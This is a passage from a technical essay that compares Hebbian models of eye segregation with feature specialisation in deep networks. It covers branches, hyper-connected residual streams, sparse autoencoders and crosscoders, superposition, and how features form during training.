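The bracket contains the remaining error, which both branches share. The factor before it is the product of the other weights in the same branch. With one layer, this factor is 1 and both branches grow equally fast. With two, their strengths grow by the same percentage. With three or more, the stronger branch grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio between their strengths increases. The table shows the outcome when A starts at strength 0.00133 and B at 0.001.

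| Layers in each branch | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

AlexNet's branches have two layers, and the weights that later read from each branch act as a third, so the loop could operate there.

Strong connections can therefore grow faster in a deep network, as they do in the nonlinear Hebbian models that segregate inputs without subtraction. The branches also compete, because the target limits their combined strength. But this limit applies to each feature separately, and nothing here limits the total strength of each branch. A branch that starts out stronger on every feature could take them all, just as one cell in the Hebbian model could capture both eyes when only the total weight leaving each eye was fixed. Dividing features between branches requires some limit on each branch, such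 as its number of units.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier by adding the outputs of 16 small networks, or branches. Some branches came to serve particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing. Filter size played no part in this, because the branches had identical designs and differed only in their random starting weights. Two of the most useful branches divided horses, deer and birds by viewpoint. One made its most confident predictions on close-ups of heads, and the other on whole bodies. In a toy problem with four data points, nearly all the branches added beyond the first few stayed inactive.

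Their explanation is that each branch's gradient is the product of an error that all the branches share and that branch's own sensitivity to its weights. Once some branches have solved an example, the shared error disappears and the other branches stop learning from that example.

### The neural race

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses networks whose pathways learn at different speeds. The networks are linear apart from gates, which switch pathways on or off for each example. In the main task, inputs arrive through one of M input groups and the answer must leave through one of M output groups. This gives M² possible routes, all requiring the same calculation. The network could learn a separate pathway for each route or send them all through a shared middle layer.

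Let P be the number of routes that share a middle layer, b₁ the weight in the first and last layers, and b₂ the weight in the middle. For inputs with an average square of 1, the equations are

τ db₁/dt = (√P/M²) b₁b₂ (s − b₁²b₂)

τ db₂/dt = (P/M²) b₁² (s − b₁²b₂),

where s is the strength to be learned. Sharing speeds up learning because more training examples pass through the same weights. With ten groups at each end, a fully shared pathway has P = 100 and a dedicated one has P = 1. If s and τ are 1 and all weights start at 0.2, the shared pathway reaches half strength at about t = 17. A dedicated pathway, learning alone, takes until about t = 413.

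When a network contains both shared and dedicated pathways, the shared pathway removes the error before the dedicated ones have learned much. In this example, the dedicated weights rise only from 0.2 to about 0.21 and then stop growing. Under subtractive normalisation, by contrast, the total weight is fixed, so the weaker weights shrink to their lower limit as the stronger ones grow.

The race also tends to combine inputs rather than separate them. In the simulations by Saxe and colleagues, inputs from different groups that needed the same processing produced the same activity in the hidden layer, so the network could handle routes it had not been trained on. On altered images from CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits, it performed about as well on these routes as on trained ones once training covered roughly 40 per cent of all routes. This required small starting weights, since large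 ones left each group with its own random features.

For the two eyes, this account would predict binocular cells wherever both eyes' signals need the same processing, whereas subtractive normalisation would still produce monocular cells. Branches can separate in a neural race, but only where different processing is useful or where sharing gives too small a speed advantage.

The structure of the task and data may also explain specialisation among a transformer's attention heads. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed the heads of a two-layer language model through training and estimated how precisely each head's weights had to be set to keep the loss low. The heads started with similar values, then diverged into groups that matched their eventual jobs, such as attending to the previous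 word or continuing a repeated pattern. Two heads continued repeated patterns, but one of them mattered more for computer code. The researchers suspect that patterns in the data drive this specialisation, but they varied the data only when measuring the heads, not when training the model, so they couldn't test this directly.

### Transformers with several residual streams

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the transformer's single residual stream with several parallel ones. If xⱼ is the vector in stream j, a block of computation, F, changes stream i to

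xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ + qᵢ F(Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ).

The block reads each stream j with weight pⱼ and writes its result to each stream i with weight qᵢ. The matrix A mixes the streams directly. All the streams start as copies of the same vector, and the network adds them at the end. In a language model with a billion parameters, four streams raised average accuracy on a group of tests from 62.5 to 64.4 per cent, and eight did no better.

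Mixing can make training unstable because its effects multiply from block to block. If each of 86 mixing steps enlarged the signal by 5 per cent, it would end up about 66 times its original size. In *mHC* (2025), Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek therefore required the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released family of language models that uses this manifold-constrained version, mHC.

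To enforce the constraint, the method exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then repeatedly divides each row and then each column by its total (*mHC-SSM*, 2026). Suppose the positive entries form rows of (3, 1) and (1, 1). Dividing by the row totals gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), but the columns now add up to 1.25 and 0.75. Dividing by those totals gives (0.60, 0.33) and (0.40, 0.67), so the rows no longer add up to exactly 1. Further rounds bring the rows closer to (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63). In practice, mHC uses 20 rounds, which satisfy the constraint only approximately (*oHC*, 2026).

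This matrix has fixed row and column totals, so it resembles the Hebbian model that fixes the total weight into each cell and out of each eye. But the matrix's totals are fixed by division, a multiplicative constraint that here shrinks differences that subtractive normalisation would let grow. Applying the final matrix above preserves the sum of the two streams but reduces their difference to about 27 per cent of its previous size.

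Two mixed streams can therefore move apart only if blocks write to them unequally. The constraint does not make the streams compete for these writes. In mHC, each reading weight lies between 0 and 1 and each writing weight between 0 and 2. Neither set of weights has a fixed total, so a block can increase its weight on one stream without reducing its weight on another.

### Whether the streams specialise

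In 2026, several groups measured what trained streams do and found partial specialisation, redundancy and collapse in different models. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC language model with 781 million parameters. Its four streams formed two groups of similar streams in the middle layers, then became alike again by the end. To test whether similar streams had the same function, the researchers set a pair of streams to zero and then restored one. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either undid at least 74 per cent of the damage on average, so each could largely replace the other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67 per cent. They found no pair in which both streams were necessary.

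*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports that one stream dominated in smaller models, with 120 and 360 million parameters. Most blocks read mainly from this stream and wrote mainly to it. From the fifth layer onwards, it also held most of the interpretable features that could be assigned to a stream. The paper proposes that a stream with a small early lead receives more updates, grows larger and so contributes more to later blocks. This resembles the loop proposed for branches, and here too, nothing prevents one stream from dominating completely.

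Starting all streams as identical copies seems to contribute to the collapse. When Alimaskina and colleagues gave each stream slightly different, trainable scaling factors at the start, the streams became more equal in size and the models predicted text better. In models with up to 16 streams, more of the streams contributed, but still unevenly.

A large model can avoid complete collapse. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and four streams. A typical block used about two streams, but the dominant stream changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source for 32 of the 44 blocks in the first half, and streams 2 and 3 for 36 of the 42 in the second. After the first layer, the cosine similarity between streams averaged 0.40, so they pointed in clearly different directions. Removing the stream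 with the smallest reading or writing weight at each block raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by at most 2.7 per cent. Keeping only the two streams with the largest weights raised it by 12 to 14 per cent.

Direct mixing mattered mainly in the first half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Preventing it there raised perplexity by 41 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent in the second half, where each stream already passed through almost unchanged. A mixing matrix that leaves every stream separate has only ones and zeros, so it resembles saturated Hebbian weights. But Zhao and colleagues had only the finished model, so they couldn't tell whether mixing had little value in later layers or whether the repeated division had weakened the gradient that would have increased mixing.

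Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, come closest to identifying a cause. They trained a text-search model on two objectives: matching documents by words and matching them by meaning. In one version, each objective read from its own half of the streams at the end of the network. In the control, both objectives read the average of all the streams. The architecture and training data were otherwise the same.

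The streams in the control stayed very similar throughout. With separate objectives and four streams, the similarity between streams serving different objectives fell to about 0.26 in the final layers, while streams serving the same objective stayed at about 0.99. In the two-stream version, mixing between streams also nearly stopped in those layers but stayed near its starting level in the control. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented direct mixing in all layers, separate objectives still improved the search results by about the same amount. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the part of the network with fixed row and column totals.

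Here, the separation changed with the task while the inputs stayed the same, which is evidence against input correlations as its cause. That evidence is limited because training was short and began from an existing single-stream model. The streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, separated without separate objectives. The size of the separation also depends on the measure. Agarwal and colleagues also measured how similarly the streams arrange the inputs relative to one another, and this similarity stayed close to 1 even in the specialised model. Streams can evidently point in different directions while containing much the same information.

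### A test for Hebbian separation

Evidence for the Hebbian mechanism would have to show that separation follows the correlations among the inputs when the task stays the same. It should also disappear in the predicted cases when the limit on total weight changes from subtractive to multiplicative. The predictions come from the two-eye cell, with weights that start at (0.55, 0.45), stay between 0 and 1, and always add up to 1. The gradient-trained cell's target is the sum of both eyes' signals.

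| Correlation between the eyes | Limit on total weight | Hebbian cell | Gradient-trained cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Subtractive | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.4 | Multiplicative | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −0.2 | Subtractive | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| −0.2 | Multiplicative | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Only the Hebbian cell's outcome depends on the correlation and the form of the limit. No published study appears to have varied both in a branched network.

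One version of the experiment would use an image classifier with two identical branches, and vary how strongly colour and brightness are correlated across the images while keeping the labelling rule fixed. Each unit's incoming weights would have a floor, a ceiling and a fixed total, with the total enforced by subtraction in some networks and division in others. Training would have to continue until the loss stopped falling, because correlations also affect how quickly gradient descent learns each feature. A separation that matched the Hebbian column would be strong evidence for the kind of competition that subtractive normalisation produces. A mismatch would not rule out nonlinear forms of Hebbian competition, since those can segregate positively correlated inputs under a multiplicative limit.

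Recording the weights throughout training would help distinguish competition from a neural race. When one branch takes over a feature, competition for a fixed total should reduce the other branch's weights for that feature. In a race, those weights should stop growing and then shrink no faster than they would from weight decay alone.

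## How features persist and change across transformer layers

A transformer can carry a feature from one layer to the next without learning any connection between them. Each block of computation adds its output, f, to the residual stream:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + f(xₗ)

If the block writes nothing, the next layer receives the same vector unchanged. In a stacked Hebbian network, a layer with zero weights would pass on nothing, because everything has to go through W. For a linear block with f(x) = Wx, the correlations that reach the next layer are no longer WCWᵀ but

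C′ = (I + W)C(I + W)ᵀ,

where I stands for the copy.

Suppose the signals from the two eyes, x_L and x_R, have a correlation of 0.4, and a layer has learned binocular weights, so each of its outputs is the average of the two. In a stack without residual connections, no later layer could separate the eyes. A residual network keeps a copy of the input and adds the average to each entry, which gives 1.5x_L + 0.5x_R and 0.5x_L + 1.5x_R. Subtracting one from the other still gives x_L − x_R at full strength. The common mode's eigenvalue rises from 1.4 to 5.6, but the difference mode's stays at 0.6, so a later layer can learn from the difference.

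Finding the same feature in two layers of a transformer is little evidence that the later layer learned it, because the residual stream can carry a copy forward from the earlier layer. A copied feature can still become weaker relative to the rest of the stream. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that the stream's vectors grow longer with depth in several language models. Blocks normally rescale these vectors to a fixed length before reading them, so if a vector's length doubles, a feature copied at constant strength reaches the next block half as strong.

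### Matching features between layers

To follow features through a model, researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer. It computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b) and x̂ = W_dec z + b′,

where x̂ is its reconstruction of the stream x, and training keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec gives that feature's direction. Two features in different layers can then count as the same if their directions are similar or if they are active on the same words.

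These tests can disagree even when the stream copies a feature perfectly. Suppose a feature starts as a vector of length 1, and each of the next three blocks responds to it by adding a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosine similarity between one layer and the next is 0.80, then 0.86, then 0.89, but the similarity to the original direction falls to 0.69 after two blocks and 0.61 after three. With a threshold of 0.7, the feature counts as persisting from each layer to the next, but as lost after two blocks when compared with the original direction. The original vector is still there in full, and the feature is active on the same words throughout.

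*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) matched features in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, if their activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 over ten million tokens (words and word fragments). *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) matched features by direction instead, using the same autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and another set for Google's Gemma 2 2B. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) paired every feature in one layer of Gemma 2 with exactly one in another, choosing the pairing that made the autoencoders' weights most alike. A language model then judged whether descriptions of the paired features meant the same thing.

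| Study | Model | Test for a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Correlated activity, at least 0.95 | More than half of features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | Similar direction, cosine at least 0.3 | 13% of features persist from the first layer to the second, 84% to the third, and 60–70% at later steps |
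| Cho and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Similar direction | 17% persist at the first step, 48% at the second, and over 95% at later steps |
| Balagansky and colleagues | Gemma 2 | One-to-one pairing of weights, then similar descriptions | Meaning stays similar for about five layers from layers 10, 12 and 20 |

Part of the disagreement over GPT-2 Small comes from the thresholds. Balcells and colleagues require a correlation of 0.95, which they chose by looking at pairs of features and asking whether their descriptions seemed equivalent, so it is a strict test of identical meaning. If a feature is active on 100 tokens and its successor on only 90 of those, at equal strength, their correlation is about 0.949, and the test counts one feature as lost and another as new. Many features narrow in this way. Balcells and colleagues describe one that responds to "evidence" in law, economics and science,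 and a later one that responds mainly to evidence in court. A cosine threshold of 0.3 is much looser, at about three times the similarity of a random pair.

The first layer is harder to explain this way, because the looser test found fewer matches there. The first block may change many features' directions without changing when they are active. Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for the word "panic" through six layers and found a correlation of 0.97 between its activity in the first and second layers.

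Some of the apparent change between layers comes from the autoencoders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares autoencoders that have the same number of features but allow different numbers to be active at once. Only 50 to 76 per cent of the features in one had a match in the other, at a cosine of 0.7. Balagansky and colleagues had a similar problem when they found almost no features with the same meaning in Gemma's early layers. The autoencoders for those layers differed widely in how many features they activated, and choosing more similar ones improved the match. Without comparing two autoencoders trained on the same layer, we can't tell how much of a mismatch between layers comes from the model.

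Comparing only neighbouring layers can also miss features that persist. According to *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025), features found in a model's early layers became much less active in the middle layers and partly returned near the output. Matching features from one layer to the next could count such a feature as lost and later as new.

### Copied, processed and new features

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the features that a layer of Gemma 2 2B copies from those it computes. Two parts of a layer write to the stream: attention and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's vector separately. For each feature after a layer, they looked for the closest direction in the stream before the layer and in the output of each part. A feature with a match only in the earlier stream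 was probably copied. If it also had a match in the attention or MLP output, the layer had probably processed it. If it had a match only in those outputs, it was probably new.

Up to about layer 5, many features had no clear source. The MLPs then contributed new features until about layer 18, after which most features came from the residual stream. Laptev and colleagues checked these links by removing a feature's apparent source from the model's activity. Removing the closest match switched the later feature off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing sources in the residual stream had the largest effect, as expected if those features were copied from earlier layers.

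Deleting features also shows that later layers use features from earlier ones. Cho and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word and found that deleting one lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. Deletions in early layers disrupted the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly. But the size of the effect depended on the autoencoder. With one family, the word's rank among the model's predictions recovered to within a factor of two of its original value 96 to 98 per cent of the time.

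Balagansky and colleagues tested their matches by skipping a layer and using the matched features to predict its output. From the tenth layer on, this did little damage to the model's predictions. Reusing the previous layer's reconstruction worked about as well, so the test mainly shows that a single late layer changes the residual stream very little, more than that the matches are correct.

### One set of features for several layers

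Lawson and colleagues avoided having to match features between layers by training a single autoencoder on all the layers of a model together, so that each feature has the same direction at every layer. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over ten million tokens, individual features were active at many layers. For any one token, though, a feature was usually active at only one layer, and the spread of its activity across layers was only 1 to 10 per cent of the spread over all tokens. Adjusting for known changes in the residual stream's coordinates between layers made little difference.

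This result is weaker evidence against copying than it appears, because changes in a feature's direction could also produce it. So could the autoencoder's limit on active features. The limit was 32 per token and layer in the main experiments, so a copied feature would disappear from the results whenever 32 others were stronger.

A crosscoder allows a feature's direction to change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, compute one list of feature activities from all the layers together, then reconstruct each layer with its own decoder:

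z = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ xₗ + b), x̂ₗ = W_decˡ z + bˡ

A feature counts as the same in two layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction differs between them. Counting features this way can make the description of a model much simpler. Suppose two features are present in five successive layers, and the model combines them into another feature that is present in the last three. Separate autoencoders for each layer would list 13 features in total, whereas an ideal crosscoder would list three.

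In an 18-layer model, most crosscoder features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their directions were more stable than chance but drifted substantially, even where the features stayed strong. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that features are "not simply passively relayed". Another crosscoder compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. Its features fell into three clear groups, those found only in the stream, only in the output, or in both. Features found in both often had quite different directions in each, so MLPs seem to rewrite many existing features along a new direction, as in the example with three blocks. Features found only in the output were often more abstract. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and drew on earlier features that each responded to one such word.

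The basic crosscoder can't show where a feature came from, because it may use activity in the last layer to detect a feature in the first. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at only one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Those outputs contain only what a block adds, so the transcoder is better for distinguishing a feature that later layers keep rewriting from one that the stream merely copies.

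A crosscoder can also make a feature seem more widespread than it is. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers each of four language models. Researchers usually measure a feature's presence in a layer by the length of its decoder vector there. By this measure, features in Pythia-410M were spread over more than seven of the eight layers. But when Demou and colleagues blanked out one layer at a time and recorded how much each feature's activity changed, they found that it depended on only about two layers on average.

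The second measure also has a weakness. A feature can show low dependence on other layers even if the stream copies it perfectly through all eight, because a crosscoder needs to read only one layer to detect it. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the number of layers a feature depended on by tying the layers' weights together and randomly hiding layers during training. The resulting features were more meaningful, such as features for US states or for words of regret and disgust. But hiding layers rewards the crosscoder for spreading features out, so the results can't establish how widely the model itself spreads them.

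### Superposition

If a transformer gave each dimension of its residual stream to one feature, as a segregated cell gives all its weight to one eye, GPT-2 Small could represent 768 features at a time. The autoencoders for that model have 24,576 features per layer. Researchers chose that number, so it isn't a count of the model's true features, but the interpretable ones still far outnumber the dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

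*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in a small network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When most features are active at once, the network keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. As features become rarer, it represents more of them than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, five features can point to the corners of a pentagon, 72° apart. If only the first is active, the overlaps give the five outputs raw values of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU reduce these to 0.69 for the first and zero for the others. The code fails if the first and third are active together, because they largely cancel. Their outputs are then both zero, while the inactive second feature has an output of 0.31.

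The features do compete here for a fixed total. The share of a dimension that feature i occupies is

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's vector in the compressed space and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Each feature in the pentagon has a share of 0.4, and the five shares add up to the two available dimensions. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), trained toy models use nearly all of this capacity. If they use all of it, the paper proves, the features divide into groups that no longer take capacity from one another, with an even arrangement inside each group.

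This limits a total, as subtractive normalisation does, but nothing saturates here. In the pentagon, five features keep equal partial shares. One-winner segregation describes the toy model well only when features are dense, with some getting a whole dimension and others none. It is unclear how far the neat shapes extend to real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* warns that they seem "too elegant to be true" and may partly reflect the toy model.

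### Where correlated features go

The simplest toy models assume that features are independent, but real features are not. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that correlated features tend to get directions at right angles if there is room, and neighbouring directions if there isn't. Features that are rarely active together tend to point in opposite directions. Neighbouring directions work for correlated features in the pentagon because, when two neighbouring features are active together, each adds 0.31 to the other and the bias removes it, so both come out as exactly 1.

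*The Persian Rug* (2024) notes that the linear version of its model is closely related to principal component analysis, though it leaves correlated features as an open question for the nonlinear version. Similarly, a linear network that has to compress the two eyes' signals into one dimension gives them the same direction when their correlation is positive and opposite directions when it is negative. Hebbian learning with a multiplicative limit leads to the same result. Subtractive normalisation would separate positively correlated inputs, so the way features share space in these models is evidence against it as an analogue.

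Features in real text have more complicated correlations than those in the early toy models. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trains networks to compress about 1.6 million passages, each reduced to a list of the common words it contains. The true features are known because they are the words, and their correlations are realistic. A few broad patterns account for much of the variation in which words occur together. A network can exploit this by giving words from the same topic similar directions, much as word2vec does.

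Measurements in GPT-2 Small only partly fit the toy models. Balcells and colleagues found clusters of features that were active on related words. In the clusters they show, features in the same layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. But Cho and colleagues' single-word features are almost never active together, so according to the toy models their directions should point apart. Their average cosine similarity was instead 0.10, slightly higher than the 0.02 for other features. Their directions may share a component that marks them all as whole words.

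### How later layers change earlier ones

In a stack of Hebbian layers such as Linsker's, later layers can't improve earlier ones. Gradient descent trains all the layers together, and the residual stream gives early layers a direct route to the error. If J is the table of how each output of a block depends on each of its inputs, the error signals for the stream before and after the block are related by

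δₗ = δₗ₊₁ + Jᵀδₗ₊₁.

The first term is the copy again, running backwards, so even a block that has learned nothing passes the error signal down intact.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li argue that this simultaneous training is essential for learning complex features from simpler ones. In *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019), they consider a target made of a simple part, F(x), and a smaller part, αG(F(x)), that a network can compute only by processing F(x) further. Training the first layer alone fits it to both parts, but the layer can't compute G, so it learns F with an error of about α. If that layer is then frozen, the second layer has to compute G from the flawed version of F, and the error may be impossible to correct.

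Suppose the target is x₁ + 0.2x₁², and a second input, x₂, is uncorrelated with x₁ but has an average product of 0.5 with x₁². Both inputs average zero, x₂ has an average square of 1, x₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a bias takes care of constants. A linear first layer fits the target best with h = x₁ + 0.1x₂, where x₂ is a poor substitute for x₁². If this layer is then frozen, a second layer that adds a multiple of h² can't remove the unwanted x₂. If both layers train together, the second layer begins to supply the square, so x₂ is no longer useful. Its weight falls to zero, and the network can fit the target exactly.

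*Backward Feature Correction* (2020) extends this argument from two hidden layers to many. It proves that a variant of gradient descent can learn such layered targets, with later layers correcting the features of earlier ones, in the extreme case as far back as the first layer. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the corrections were mostly local, so training a layer mainly improved the few layers just below it. The proof assumes that the simpler parts of the target contribute much more to it than the complex parts. In experiments without that gap, networks failed to learn the hierarchy, even though the labels came from another network of the right form.

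Later work gives this argument only indirect support. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers went through a phase in which their activities collapsed into fewer dimensions. In all 32 combinations of task and model size, the collapse was strongest in the last layer and weakest in the first. In one four-layer model, the effective number of dimensions was 8.2 in the first layer and 1.7 in the last. Once a model had learned its task, the last layer stayed compressed while the middle layers became more varied again. This is hard to reconcile with learning that simply proceeds from the first layer to the last, but the paper measures how many dimensions each layer uses, not whether its features become more accurate.

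Layer-by-layer training doesn't always fail. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) trains one-layer transformers to reason by analogy, and training their parts in stages produced the same pattern of successes and failures as training them together. The task may be so simple that the early features need no correction. Allen-Zhu and Li would predict the gap between SoftHebb and backpropagation on ImageNet, which is a harder task, but SoftHebb also trains its hidden layers without labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer-by-layer training. A direct test in a language model would block error signals from the later layers during part of training and check whether the early features got worse.

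### When features form during training

If features built up as they do in Linsker's network, those in early layers would form first, and later layers would then learn from them. Researchers can look for this in the Pythia language models, because their developers published copies saved throughout training.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on copies of a model saved during training instead of on different layers. They used 32 copies each of two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and studied a middle layer in each. Some features existed before any training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features' directions also changed sharply around then, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They turned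 more slowly afterwards, and most features lasted for over 60 per cent of the saved copies.

Simple features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous word appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense, because recognising a repeated sequence depends on knowing which word came before. Across a random sample of 100 features, though, the correlation between a feature's complexity and when it was strongest was only 0.31.

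Two other studies of training checkpoints broadly agree on the order in which features form. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that features for particular tokens are present from the start, while those for concepts emerge gradually. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), features shared by early checkpoints of a Pythia model include detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists". Token features can exist without training because each token starts with its own random embedding, which the residual stream carries to later layers. Even an untrained middle layer therefore contains a direction for each token.

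Crosscoders that compare models have their own artefacts. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one of two models tended to be active too often, and on too many unrelated things, to interpret easily. A feature that seems to belong to only one stage of training might be a similar artefact. Ge and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their measure of a feature's strength with separate linear classifiers.

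These results don't show whether layers learn in order. Ge and colleagues followed one layer per model, and simple features could form before complex ones in that layer whether or not the layers below had finished learning. The shared turning point at step 1,000 suggests that many features in a layer change together. Researchers could compare when the same feature forms at different depths by training a crosscoder on several layers and checkpoints at once. They would need to distinguish learning from copying, because a feature that forms in layer 3 can appear in layer 10 at the same training step without any change to layer 10.
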